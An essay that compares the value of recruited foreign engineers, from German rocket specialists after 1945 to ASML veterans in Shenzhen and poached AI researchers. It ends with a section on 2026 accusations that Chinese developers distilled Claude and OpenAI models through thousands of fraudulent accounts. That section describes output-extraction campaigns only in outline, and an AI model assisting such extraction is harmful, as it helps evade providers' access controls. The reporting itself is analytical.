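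## What the recruits were worth: historians and economists look back

Britain and France hired from the same group of Germans and got very different results, so a recruit's worth depended a good deal on who employed him. Harrison similarly values each thing the Soviet Union took from Germany by how much it added to what the country already had in 1945. He thinks the engineers added least.

Harrison ranks first the practical concept of a long-range rocket, meaning the knowledge that one could work. He ranks the captured missiles, parts, documents and factories second, and the German specialists last. He admits that one might expect the opposite order. Theories of economic growth usually put the most weight on people's skills, less on equipment, and least on ideas that exist apart from the people who had them.

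He reverses the order because the Soviet Union lacked some of these things much more than others. It had its own rocket specialists, who were as good as the Germans. It also had working rockets, design offices and factories, though they covered a much narrower range than Germany's. But it had no concept of a V-2 until the Germans supplied one. Germany had spent heavily to find out that such a missile was possible, and everyone else could learn this for free. The V-2 programme may have cost Germany one and a half times as much as the atomic bomb cost the United States, which had a far larger economy.

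Another reason Harrison ranks the specialists last is that the Soviet Union wasted them. He describes the joint work in Thuringia as collaboration, but calls the treatment of the Germans after October 1946 "predatory". Soviet officials wanted the deportees to hand over what they knew and gave them no independent role. This destroyed the teamwork on which much of their knowledge depended. Soviet engineers still built a successful team under Korolev, so Harrison concludes that the country absorbed German missile technology largely with its own people.

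### Low value or bad use?

The ranking could be right about what the Soviet Union got whichever reason mattered more, but a government deciding whether to hire foreign engineers needs to know which one did. If the Germans only duplicated skills that the Soviets already had, treating them better would have gained little, but if the Soviets wasted them, it might have gained a lot.

There is good evidence of wasted talent. Mick writes that in 1946 the rocket engineers in the Soviet zone had better working conditions than their rivals under American or British control, and that Gröttrup had more say over his work than von Braun did. The leading Germans were still highly motivated just after the deportation, but some of those on Gorodomlya began to hold back as early as 1947 and 1948. Many came to believe that good ideas would only lengthen their stay, and after 1949 many leading scientists refused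 new responsibilities. Mick points out that nobody can tell whether a scientist is unwilling or unable to be creative, so the island's modest output is a poor measure of how much its engineers knew.

In October 1951 Lavrenty Beria, one of Stalin's closest deputies, ordered a report on the Germans at NII-88. Ustinov (1951), the minister in charge, replied with a year-by-year list of their work. In 1947 they had installed and adjusted special machinery from Germany, including the machines that welded the V-2's tail sections. They had also helped assemble ten missiles and given "considerable help" at the test range. He was less impressed by their later rockets. He wrote that continuing with the 1949 designs had seemed inadvisable because they were unwieldy and left problems of aerodynamics and propellant supply unsolved.

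But the Germans had also produced a steady supply of test equipment. Ustinov lists fuel gauges, thrust sensors, balances that measure the forces on a model in a wind tunnel, and several simulators, the first for testing a rocket together with its control system. NII-88 itself was using some of the simulators and balances. So Willy Ley's claim that the Germans built nothing for the Russians is unfair even to those on the island. At North American Aviation, too, a few Peenemünde veterans had been most useful in testing.

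Ustinov concluded that the Germans had helped considerably to restore the German designs, especially at first, and that Soviet designers had used some of their later work. But by 1951 the Germans were no longer helping much. He blamed their long separation from modern science and technology, which his own ministry had arranged. He had also decided the year before to phase out their work on advanced missiles, so he had some reason to tell Beria that the country could do without them.

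The value of the people is also hard to separate from that of the documents. The main job of the Germans in Thuringia was to redraw the V-2. If those drawings count as documents in Harrison's ranking, the people who made them get too little credit.

His principle that an asset is worth more to a country that lacks it holds up better than the ranking, especially when applied to each skill separately. Soviet factories could build the V-2's body, and Glushko already knew a great deal about engines. The Soviets were much weaker in guidance, where two German specialists made a clear difference in 1947. Most of the Germans in Soviet hands were of middle or lower rank, so a more senior group might have filled more such gaps.

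The case for putting the concept first is mixed. The Soviet Union had V-2 parts from September 1944, but no ministry took charge of rocketry until 1946, so knowing that the missile worked was evidently not enough. That knowledge was also available to everyone, including Britain, which had more reason than most to take the V-2 seriously and still cut back its long-range work in 1948. The concept may have been worth more in total than anything else, but it cannot explain why one victor got ahead of another. Governments also didn't have to decide whether to acquire it, as they did have to decide how much to spend on people.

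In a footnote, Harrison allows that the Germans probably mattered more to the Americans. The United States had no shortage of engineers, but this still fits his principle if the country lacked a team that had already built a large rocket. Egypt is harder to explain, because it had few rocket engineers of its own and should have gained the most from the Germans, yet they left no usable weapon behind. Recruits seem to have been most valuable to countries that already had many capable engineers but lacked a particular kind of experience.

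National pride has influenced much of the testimony. Siddiqi named the issue in the title of his 2009 article, "Germans in Russia: Cold War, Technology Transfer and National Identity". Soviet writers long avoided admitting that Germany had led in rocketry. Even Grigory Tokaty, a Soviet rocket specialist who was free to write what he liked after defecting to Britain in 1948, stressed the Soviet Union's own early work. At the other extreme, the historian Antony Sutton argued in the 1960s and 1970s that most Soviet machinery had Western origins. Harrison takes neither side and follows researchers at the University of Birmingham who accepted that the Soviet Union was behind overall but examined, industry by industry, where it led and where it lagged.

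### How to estimate the years saved

The time that recruits saved is the gap between when a country built its missile and when it would have built it without them. Only the first date is on record. Historians have to estimate the second by imagining how events would have gone with something missing, and published estimates differ partly because historians leave out different things.

A CIA report that appears in *Challenge to Apollo* considers the V-2 and the engineers separately. According to the report, Germany's wartime success undoubtedly persuaded Stalin and his colleagues to support missiles on a large scale. German scientists then helped the Soviets get results much sooner, the report concludes, but the Soviets could eventually have done the job themselves. The report agrees with Harrison about the importance of the concept but gives the engineers more credit than he does.

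| Estimate by | Time saved | What is missing from the imagined history | What would have come later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neufeld | As much as a decade | The V-2 as a whole | Intercontinental missiles and space launchers |
| Chertok | Years | German help | Early Soviet missile design and development |
| CIA | A good deal, with no figure | German scientists | Soviet missiles |
| Becklake | At least 18 months | German experience with hydrogen peroxide | A family of British rocket engines |

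These estimates are compatible. Neufeld's is the longest because he leaves out the most, and Becklake's covers only a few men who knew how to handle one chemical.

Two historians who agreed about the facts could still disagree about how much credit the engineers deserve, because the answer depends on whether they count the engineers or the captured missiles and documents first. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country would need eight years to build a V-2 alone, five with captured missiles and documents, five with German engineers instead, and four with both. A historian who counts the engineers first would credit them with three of the four years saved, while a historian who counts the missiles and documents first would credit the engineers with only one.

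In this example people and documents can partly replace each other, so engineers are worth more to a country with few documents. That would make the Germans more valuable to the Soviets than to the Americans, who had 14 tons of papers. But sometimes people and captured goods are useful only together. The welding machines on Ustinov's list had come from Germany as captured equipment, and the Soviets needed Germans to help install and adjust them. If many of the captured goods required such help, it makes little sense to divide the credit between the goods and the people.

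Saving time on one part of a missile also doesn't get the whole missile finished sooner unless the other parts are ready. If Peenemünde veterans saved North American a year or two on its engine, the Atlas still had to wait for money and a lighter bomb. The later engines based on it might have been ready in time even without the veterans' help.

One way to estimate what would have happened without the recruits is to look at a similar programme that did not use them. Vanguard is the best example, and it suggests that von Braun's team brought the first American satellite forward by months. But Vanguard's engineers started work when the V-2 already existed and German knowledge had been spreading through American industry for a decade. This comparison therefore leaves out whatever the Germans contributed to American rocketry in general, and may understate their value.

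Harrison raises a more basic problem with counting the years the recruits saved. Such a count assumes that every country is following the same path, but in the 1940s nobody knew how rocketry would develop. Without the V-2, Soviet designers might have continued with rocket aircraft instead of building the same missile a few years later. Even after 1945 the two countries took different paths. The Soviets built very powerful rockets to carry heavy bombs, while the Americans spent longer making bombs small enough for cheaper rockets. Later the Americans struggled to lift heavy payloads into space, and the Soviets fell behind in nuclear weapons.

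### Émigré chemists and American patents

No one can observe how a programme would have gone without its recruits. Economists partly get around this by comparing many fields or people, only some of which received outside knowledge. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger did this for the Jewish chemists who fled to the United States after the Nazis took power in 1933.

They compared technology classes, the categories into which patent offices sort inventions. Some classes contained patents by the émigrés, and others contained patents only by other German chemists. If the émigrés made a difference, patenting by American inventors should have grown more after 1933 in the émigrés' classes than in the others. Economists call this method difference-in-differences because it subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other. The three economists also adjusted for lasting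 differences between classes and for yearly changes that affected every class.

According to the Joint Data Center's *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, American inventors produced at least 75 extra patents a year in each of the émigrés' patent classes. The average in the comparison classes was 241, so the increase was at least 31 per cent. This fairly measures the émigrés' effect only if patenting in both sets of classes would have grown at the same rate without them.

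The extra patents belonged to American inventors, so the increase came from the émigrés' effect on other people and not simply from their own inventions. *Jews who fled Nazis revolutionized US science, Stanford economist says (2014)* explains that the émigrés attracted new researchers to their fields, and those researchers trained others. The effect was large even though America did not make good use of everyone who came. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the economists cite accounts of how hard it was to get a visa and how antisemitism kept émigrés out of jobs, including at universities.

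The result does not fit well with a simple reading of Harrison, because the United States already had plenty of chemists in 1933 and the newcomers still made a big difference. It also gives a rough idea of what people can add to documents. Patents are public, so Americans could read German chemists' patents in both sets of classes, but only the émigrés' classes also gained the chemists. The 31 per cent is therefore closer to the value of having the people in addition to their papers than to the value of German chemistry as a whole.

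But the émigrés' influence depended on contact with other researchers. The émigrés could publish, teach and work with anyone interested, while the Germans on Gorodomlya met few Soviet engineers until their last years there. Von Braun's team was in between, because much of its work was secret but it trained and led a large American staff.

### East German espionage

East Germany obtained Western technical documents without bringing over the people who wrote them. Its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, recruited informants in West Germany and passed the material they sent, including some physical objects, to researchers in state-owned companies. The Stasi had offices inside some of these companies, where senior employees could suggest which Western technologies to target. East Germany also had the staff to use the material, since it employed a larger share of its people in research and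 development than West Germany did.

The value of this espionage is hard to measure because the Stasi may have concentrated on industries that were already catching up, or on those that were falling behind. Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson therefore studied informants who suddenly stopped supplying information for reasons that had little to do with East German industry, such as retiring or losing their jobs. They found that espionage had raised East German productivity by 9.5 per cent, as Hünermund and Hipp report in *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall* (2025).

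That is a large gain from stolen information, though it left East Germany well behind the West. It shows that documents and samples can be valuable without their creators, at least to a country with enough trained people to interpret them. The Stasi's informants also kept reporting for decades, whereas the V-2 papers arrived once, in 1945, and then went out of date.

Hünermund and Hipp looked at what happened to East German inventors after the country collapsed. They identified 25,218 inventors active in 1989 and 1990 and searched for them in German patent records up to 2000. Only 6.7 per cent patented again. The researchers then compared inventors in fields where the Stasi had obtained a lot of information with those in fields where it had obtained little.

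Because the Stasi chose its targets, they used sudden departures of informants, as Glitz and Meyersson had. They also made a separate estimate from informants already active in 1970, keeping the mix of industries those informants reported on fixed at that year's. The two methods gave nearly the same result. When the flow of stolen information rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much fields typically differ, the chance that an inventor would patent again rose by 0.6 percentage points, or 9 per cent of the average.

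The inventor's surroundings mattered much more. A one-standard-deviation increase in the local vote for the former ruling party in March 1990 reduced the chance that an inventor would patent again by about 3 percentage points, or 45 per cent of the average. Hünermund and Hipp think that people in strongly socialist communities relied on family and close friends and had fewer contacts who could give them new knowledge.

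This study is about careers, so it doesn't show whether stolen documents helped East Germany catch up. It does suggest that the inventors absorbed some of what the documents contained and could take that knowledge to a new employer. It also shows how easily a country can waste engineers without deporting anyone. West Germany gained thousands of inventors who spoke the same language, but most of their old workplaces closed or reorganised, and few of the inventors patented again. During the 1980s, by comparison, more than 15 per cent of East German inventors were still going to patent again eight years after their last application.

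Hünermund and Hipp also cite work by the economist Ferrucci on scientists who moved to the United States from former socialist countries. After they arrived, Soviet-era papers received more citations. Those papers were already in print, so the scientists seem to have made old documents more useful.

### Why nobody has measured Paperclip this way

No published study seems to estimate the effect of Paperclip with methods like these. Patents are a good record of chemistry, because chemists can readily patent what they invent, but a poor record of secret weapons work, which engineers rarely patented. Moser and her colleagues avoided physics because the émigrés in the atomic bomb project left few patents.

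It is also hard to tell whether a field that advanced quickly after 1945 did so because of its German recruits or because of wartime research funding. At the height of the war, the US government was funding the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the pre-war share. The recruiters also chose people in fields where the United States wanted to catch up, or where it feared that the Soviets would, so those fields were already unusual. Fields without recruits are an imperfect comparison too, because Allied investigators wrote more than 3,000 reports on German laboratories and companies between 1944 and 1947.

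Studying the Air Force's recruits might avoid some of these problems. The Air Force scattered them among companies, so an economist could compare firms that had similar contracts and access to the same reports but different numbers of Germans. The comparison could show what individual specialists contributed beyond the captured documents. It would reveal little about von Braun's team, because there was only one such team.

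## Hiring engineers in the 2020s: chipmaking and AI laboratories

In early 2025, a team of former ASML engineers in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen finished a prototype of a machine that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which chipmakers use to print the most advanced chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only one that has ever sold such machines. It has never sold one to a customer in China, and since 2018 the United States has pressed the Netherlands to prevent such sales. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), which relied mainly on two anonymous people with knowledge of the project, the prototype produced the light but had not yet made a working chip.

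This is about the closest parallel in the 2020s to the race for the V-2. The latecomer has hired people who have done the work before, in an industry that its rivals treat as a matter of national security. Companies competing for AI researchers have offered far higher pay, but the benefits to them are harder to see.

### The Shenzhen prototype

In 2019, China began an aggressive drive to recruit chip experts from abroad. It offered signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), plus help with buying a home. It mainly targeted recently retired engineers born in China, because they knew a lot and had fewer professional ties to hold them back. One ASML veteran received an identity card in a false name along with his bonus. Inside the laboratory, he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases.

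The two people told Reuters that reverse-engineering the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. Harrison ranked people last in the Soviet case, but by this account they would rank much higher here. The veterans also had plenty of hardware to work with. The project salvages parts from older ASML machines, buys others second-hand through intermediaries, and uses export-restricted components from the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take lithography parts apart and try to put them back together, much as North American Aviation did to learn about the V-2 engine. A camera films each desk, and anyone who reassembles a part gets a bonus. China also didn't have to come up with the concept. Jeff Koch, an analyst who used to work for ASML, pointed out that China isn't starting from zero because commercial EUV machines already exist.

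The Soviets kept their German engineers away from the main missile project, whereas China has put its recruits at the centre of its project and hidden them from everyone outside it. Isolation may still do some of the same harm. Huawei, the electronics company that coordinates much of the work, keeps its teams so isolated that they don't know what the others are doing. That could slow the project, because much of the difficulty is in making the parts work together.

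### Why the machine is hard to copy

Chipmakers print circuits by projecting patterns of light onto silicon, and a shorter wavelength allows finer lines. ASML's machine makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light by firing lasers at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, which turns the tin into a plasma at 200,000°C. Most materials absorb this light, so the machine focuses it with mirrors instead of lenses. Jacobs explains in *The myth of China's stolen EUV machine meets reality* that the mirrors are coated with molybdenum and silicon and must be accurate to less than a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre). Only the German company Zeiss makes them, and each takes months to make.

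The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* reports that an EUV machine has more than 100,000 components. Nikon and Canon long dominated lithography but never mastered EUV. ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, but commercial chips made with the technology did not follow until 2019.

Dornberger thought that the knowledge behind the V-2 was held by his team as a whole. For EUV, the team includes thousands of suppliers in several countries, and a retired ASML engineer has only part of their knowledge. The strengths and weaknesses of China's prototype fit this pattern. It can generate EUV light, and China's recruits include Lin Nan, who once ran light source technology at ASML. It lags most in optics, which ASML buys from Zeiss. ASML's machine is roughly the size of a school bus, but the prototype's builders had to make theirs many times larger to get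 enough power.

Jacobs, drawing on a report in Tom's Hardware, calls the prototype a nonfunctional patchwork of scavenged parts. Reuters describes it as operational, but both say it has made no chips. The machine only makes light, so it is far from usable in a factory, but engineers can use it to test the other parts.

### When China might have a machine of its own

| Forecast by | What they expect | When | Source |
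|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 | Reuters |
| People close to the project | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 | Reuters |
| Ahn Jin-ho, Hanyang University | A machine for mass production | Unlikely within a decade | The Korea Herald |

Bankers and suppliers give dates even further off. Kyriasoglou and Engle's *China 15 years behind in developing top chipmaking tools* reports that in September 2026 Frank Rohmund, who runs Zeiss's semiconductor business, called 15 years a "reasonable assumption". Analysts at the bank UBS had just estimated at least a decade. Infobae's *Un experto aseguró que China está 15 años atrasada en la tecnología* (2026) adds that UBS used patents on lasers and light sources to compare China's position with ASML's in 2004. ASML needed another 15 years from there, so Rohmund's figure in effect assumes that China will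 go no faster than ASML did. China could go faster because it knows the goal is reachable and has people who have reached it, or slower because it can't buy mirrors from Zeiss as ASML could.

Rohmund has a stake in the question because he opposes wider export controls, which he says speed up Chinese innovation, and has investors to reassure. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, also has investors to reassure. He called the likelihood of major Chinese competition "still pretty low" in Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is 'Pretty Low'* (2026).

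Whether China has succeeded with the previous generation of machines depends heavily on how success is defined. These machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and the best of them, called immersion machines, shine it through a layer of water. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected China to make immersion machines on a commercial scale only in the mid-2030s. A month later, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), a state-backed company in Shanghai had started mass production, and ASML's shares fell more than 7 per cent in a day. But James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts Chinese output at five lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. Output that small doesn't refute a forecast about commercial scale, but it suggests that China may reach that scale before the mid-2030s.

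In the autumn of 2026, Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing its own EUV machine but gave no date, according to the Russian news report *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). A start-up called Langdao Silex exhibited a light source that it says produces 15 watts. A commercial system needs roughly 500 watts, according to ANI's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. The real gap is probably wider. Tom's Hardware suspects, in *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, that Langdao measured the power at the plasma, whereas ASML measures it further along, after some of the light has been lost. Langdao didn't switch the source on at the exhibition. Its founders came from a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so at least some of China's EUV work comes from people with no obvious ASML past.

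### Liang Mong-song, from TSMC to SMIC

The career of the Taiwanese engineer Liang Mong-song is better evidence that hiring can work, because he helped two companies catch up. He was a senior research director at Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading maker of chips for other companies. He left in 2009, taught at a Korean university with ties to Samsung, and joined Samsung in 2011, reportedly bringing more than 20 people from TSMC with him.

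Samsung was then struggling to move from 28-nanometre chips to 20. These numbers are names for successive generations, with smaller numbers for better chips. Liang advised Samsung to skip 20 and go straight to 14. Samsung was mass-producing 14-nanometre chips about half a year before TSMC had an equivalent, and it won orders for Apple's phone chips that had previously gone to TSMC.

TSMC sued Liang, arguing that even if he revealed no secrets, he could save Samsung a great deal of time and money just by telling it which direction to take. Experienced engineers bring this kind of guidance to a new employer. According to TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015), Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015 and from disclosing information about TSMC's research staff, which Samsung could have used to recruit more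 of them. Samsung already had its 14-nanometre process by the time of the ruling.

In 2017 Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC, mainland China's largest chipmaker. SMIC had hired from TSMC from the beginning. Its founder brought in a team of TSMC engineers in 2000, according to Verdict. TSMC later accused SMIC of taking documents as well. In a 2006 lawsuit, TSMC claimed that SMIC had copied its material "typographical error for typographical error", according to LexisNexis' *TSMC v. SMIC*. The companies settled. Despite the hires and any documents it took, SMIC was still generations behind TSMC when Liang arrived.

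Three years later he wrote to the board that he had led more than 2,000 engineers through five generations of technology, from 28 nanometres to 7. He claimed that an average company would need more than ten years to do this, according to the translation in Wccftech's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted*. He was threatening to resign because SMIC had hired his former boss without consulting him, so he had a strong reason to present his record favourably. The United States had also just restricted SMIC's access to American technology, and Caixin Global (2020) reported that analysts thought it "all but certain" that the company would be limited to older technology.

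The analysts were wrong. Liang stayed, and in 2023 Huawei released a phone whose main chip SMIC had made with a 7-nanometre process. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to analyse them, confirmed this. TSMC had been selling 7-nanometre chips since 2018, so SMIC was about five years behind TSMC.

Fortune (2021) took the boardroom dispute as evidence that mainland chipmakers depend heavily on engineers from Taiwan. Liang's success at two companies makes luck a less likely explanation, but both had money, factories and thousands of engineers, and he may have picked employers that were about to advance anyway. His experience also couldn't replace the EUV machine that SMIC wasn't allowed to buy. Without EUV, SMIC has to print the finest layers in several exposures, which raises the cost. Most of China's advanced production was still at around 7 nanometres in 2026, according to The Korea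 Herald.

### What an AI researcher can carry

A researcher who has helped train a large AI model knows which methods worked, and which ones looked promising in small experiments but failed in large ones. Companies rarely publish the failures, and a latecomer that repeats them wastes months of computing time. The researcher can take this knowledge to a new employer, but not the computing power, the training data or the colleagues who knew how to keep the system running. So he should be worth most to a company that has plenty of chips and data but has been using them poorly.

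In 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, seemed to be trying to catch up in AI by hiring. Its Llama 4 models had a disappointing reception that April. In June it agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta disputed his description. Most other figures for such offers come from press reports and are only a rough guide.

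If Altman was right, one AI researcher could command a signing bonus of $100 million, more than 140 times the $700,000 that China offered chip experts. That may be a reasonable sum, because a company planning to spend tens of billions of dollars on data centres can recover it if the recruit's advice makes its computing even 1 per cent more productive. An AI researcher can also start experiments in his first week if the chips are available, while an ASML veteran in Shenzhen has to wait years for suitable mirrors.

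Meta's later models are a poor measure of the recruits' contribution, because the company was sharply increasing its spending on computing at the same time. Unlike the German engineers on Gorodomlya, the recruits could also leave, and at least two returned to OpenAI within weeks. Even those who stay may lose their advantage, since the methods they know can go out of date within a year or two.

Some researchers have moved from American laboratories to Chinese ones. In 2025 Wu Yonghui left Google to lead AI research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Yao Shunyu went from OpenAI to Tencent. But DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models startled American investors in January 2025, had relied largely on people educated in China. It already had good engineers and could read what American laboratories published, so it needed recruits less than Samsung or SMIC had.

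### How states and companies try to keep their experts

Since October 2022, American citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to help Chinese factories develop or make advanced chips. The rule made many of them choose between their job and their legal status, and some resigned within days. Like the Allies in 1945, the United States is trying to deny a rival people's expertise, but it doesn't have to hire them to do so. Reuters reports that China has given passports to some recruits who had become citizens of other countries, allowing them to hold dual nationality, which it officially forbids.

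Employers have weaker tools for keeping engineers. California, home to most of the large American AI laboratories, does not enforce non-compete clauses, which bar people from joining a rival for a set period. That is one reason Meta could hire so quickly. ASML's staff sign confidentiality agreements, but European privacy law limits how much the company can track them after they leave. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. He filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents, still operates in Beijing with government support.

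Taiwan has turned to prison sentences to protect chipmaking secrets. In April 2026 a court sentenced a former employee of the equipment maker Tokyo Electron to ten years in prison in a case over TSMC's secrets, and fined the company the equivalent of $4.8 million, AP reports. In China, according to press reports from 2025, officials advised leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, and DeepSeek held some employees' passports.

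Most of these measures are better at stopping engineers from taking documents than from using their experience. A prosecutor can show that someone downloaded a file, but will find it much harder to prove that advice about what not to try came from a former employer. Travel bans and the American licence rule avoid that problem because they restrict the person. However, they also stop a lot of harmless work and may put off foreigners who would otherwise have come.

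### Scientists who leave the United States

The United States trains many of the scientists it worries about losing. In *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked people who earned science and engineering doctorates at American universities between 1980 and 2019, using the addresses on their later publications to infer where they worked. About 10 per cent had left within five years and 25 per cent within 15, even though foreigners have made up more than 40 per cent of graduates since the early 1990s. The rate was between 20 and 30 per cent in both AI and semiconductors, and almost a third in quantum science.

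In the 1990s, South Korea and Taiwan were the most common Asian destinations, largely because semiconductor scientists moved there. China has led since the mid-2000s. The people who stayed in America were somewhat more productive, with patents citing their papers about 10 per cent more often in their first five years. This could be because better scientists stay or because working in America makes scientists better.

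Shvadron and colleagues looked at which countries' patents cited the scientists' work to see who benefits from it. Before the scientists left, American companies and universities accounted for about 70 per cent of these citations. For work published after the move, the American share fell to 50 per cent, while the new host country's share rose from 2 to 10 per cent. The researchers conclude that America still gains from the scientists it loses. But 50 per cent is also the American share of citations to foreign science in general, so America benefits from the emigrants' later work about as much as it would if it had never trained them.

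The rise from 2 to 10 per cent, like the study of émigré chemists, suggests that people bring something papers don't. The rise is an average over many countries, some of which have little industry that could use the science. The study that found the rise also covers only people who keep publishing and have at least five papers, so it would miss an engineer who goes to work in Shenzhen under a false name.

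## Copying an AI system instead of hiring an engineer, 2025 and 2026

An AI researcher who changes employers can tell the new company how the old one trains its models. A company can also try to copy a competitor's model directly, by training its own model on the other's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this. It said they had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

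If the accusation is true, the three companies benefited from Anthropic's work without hiring any of its staff or having access to the model's internals. Anthropic also kept Claude. Von Braun could not work in Texas and near Moscow at the same time, but an AI model can run in many places at once.

### Four ways to gain from a rival's model

The easiest way to copy an AI system is to learn from a published result. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, it included a graph showing that the model scored higher the more computing power it used to work out an answer. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an exploratory essay about economic growth after advanced AI, argues that this announcement alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. The announcement served as a demonstration, like the V-2 fragments that reached Moscow in 1944. A developer that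 publishes its methods also supplies documents.

A company can also rent access to a model, sending it questions over the internet and paying for the answers while the model stays on its owner's computers. This is closer to borrowing an expert than to hiring one. The Soviet Union similarly lent China the advisers who helped it copy the R-2, and called them home in 1960.

In distillation, a customer collects answers from another developer's strong model and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The customer keeps the trained model. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces the term to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, whose method trained one model to match the probabilities that another assigned to the possible answers. Today developers usually have only the text of the answers.

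In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used answers from OpenAI's o1 to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They selected about 5,000 answers and translated them with another OpenAI model, which gave them 10,750 training examples in two languages. This small example comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. A former Alibaba engineer said the method appeals to developers because they pay for an expensive answer once and can reuse it many times.

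Developers can also use a strong model to grade a weaker one's work. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, explains that developers train a model partly by giving it hard problems and rewarding successful attempts. Checking a sum is easy, but only a very capable model can judge whether a large program still works in every detail after being rewritten in another programming language. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for this purpose. Distillation therefore uses two of the four channels, since the stored answers are documents and the grading resembles an experienced engineer checking a junior colleague's drawings.

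The most complete way to copy an AI system is to obtain its weights, the numbers set during training that make up the model. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone can download and run these open-weight models. Others keep theirs secret, so a rival could get them only through a deal or by theft.

A model's weights are more like a whole staff than a blueprint. Skilled workers have to supply whatever a blueprint leaves out, but someone with the weights and enough computing power can use the model at once, with all the skills it gained in training. Much of that skill is like tacit knowledge, because even the model's makers can't fully write down how it works. The skills also arrive together, whereas Soviet ministries split up Gröttrup's colleagues and lost much of what they knew as a team.

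A model's weights don't come with the staff that built it, the training data, the training methods or a record of the experiments that failed. Similarly, an army can fire a captured missile without knowing how to design the next one. This limitation will matter less if models can do more to develop new models. According to CNAS, MiniMax already claims that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training.

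| Route | What the follower gets | Closest channel | What the owner can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published result | Proof that something works, sometimes with the method | Demonstration, documents | Nothing |
| Rented access | Work on request | People, on loan | Withdraw access |
| Distillation | A model with some of the original's abilities | Documents, and people as teachers | Block new requests, but not recall old answers |
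| Weights | The whole working system | People, as a complete staff | Nothing about copies already made |

"Poaching" an AI system could mean any of the last three routes, but the word is misleading because a company whose model is copied still has the model, whereas a company whose engineer is poached loses him. Copying can therefore serve the aim of exploitation but not denial. Only the owner can deny a model to others, as Anthropic tries to do by not selling access to Claude in China.

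### The accusations of 2026 and the replies

Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said it had caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic based its claims mainly on its own records, which outsiders can't check, though it said other companies had confirmed some of them. Anthropic supports limits on chip exports to China and used the accusations to argue for them.

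To show the value of the exchanges, CNAS cites an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that they contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models process. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had estimated that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens in one stage of training its R1 model. CNAS writes that each company's share of the extracted tokens would exceed this by "orders of magnitude". This is exaggerated, because an equal split would give each company only 8 to 21 times as many. The split was also far from equal, and DeepSeek had about 1 per cent of the exchanges, or fewer than 4 billion tokens if they were of typical length. By these figures, MiniMax got a great deal of training data from Claude, but DeepSeek got rather little.

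*OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September 2026. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, OpenAI said that a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning had begun on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw up to 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users, and it later found similar requests from more than 15,000 users. OpenAI linked only a core group of these users to Moonshot. It had fully stopped the campaign by 28 July.

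The campaign peaked more than a week after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July, so it is unlikely to have contributed much to that model. Most of what Moonshot obtained could only have helped with later models.

In July a senior White House official said that Moonshot had covertly copied Anthropic's most advanced model to build Kimi K3, according to Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the same week that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

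Moonshot had not publicly answered OpenAI's September accusation when the technology site The Register covered it, according to Playtech's *OpenAI, supărat că altcineva i-a „copiat tema*. China's commerce ministry replied to American accusations in July by saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. In September, after several US agencies issued a joint warning about Chinese distillation, it called the claims groundless and threatened countermeasures. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, report the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in America.

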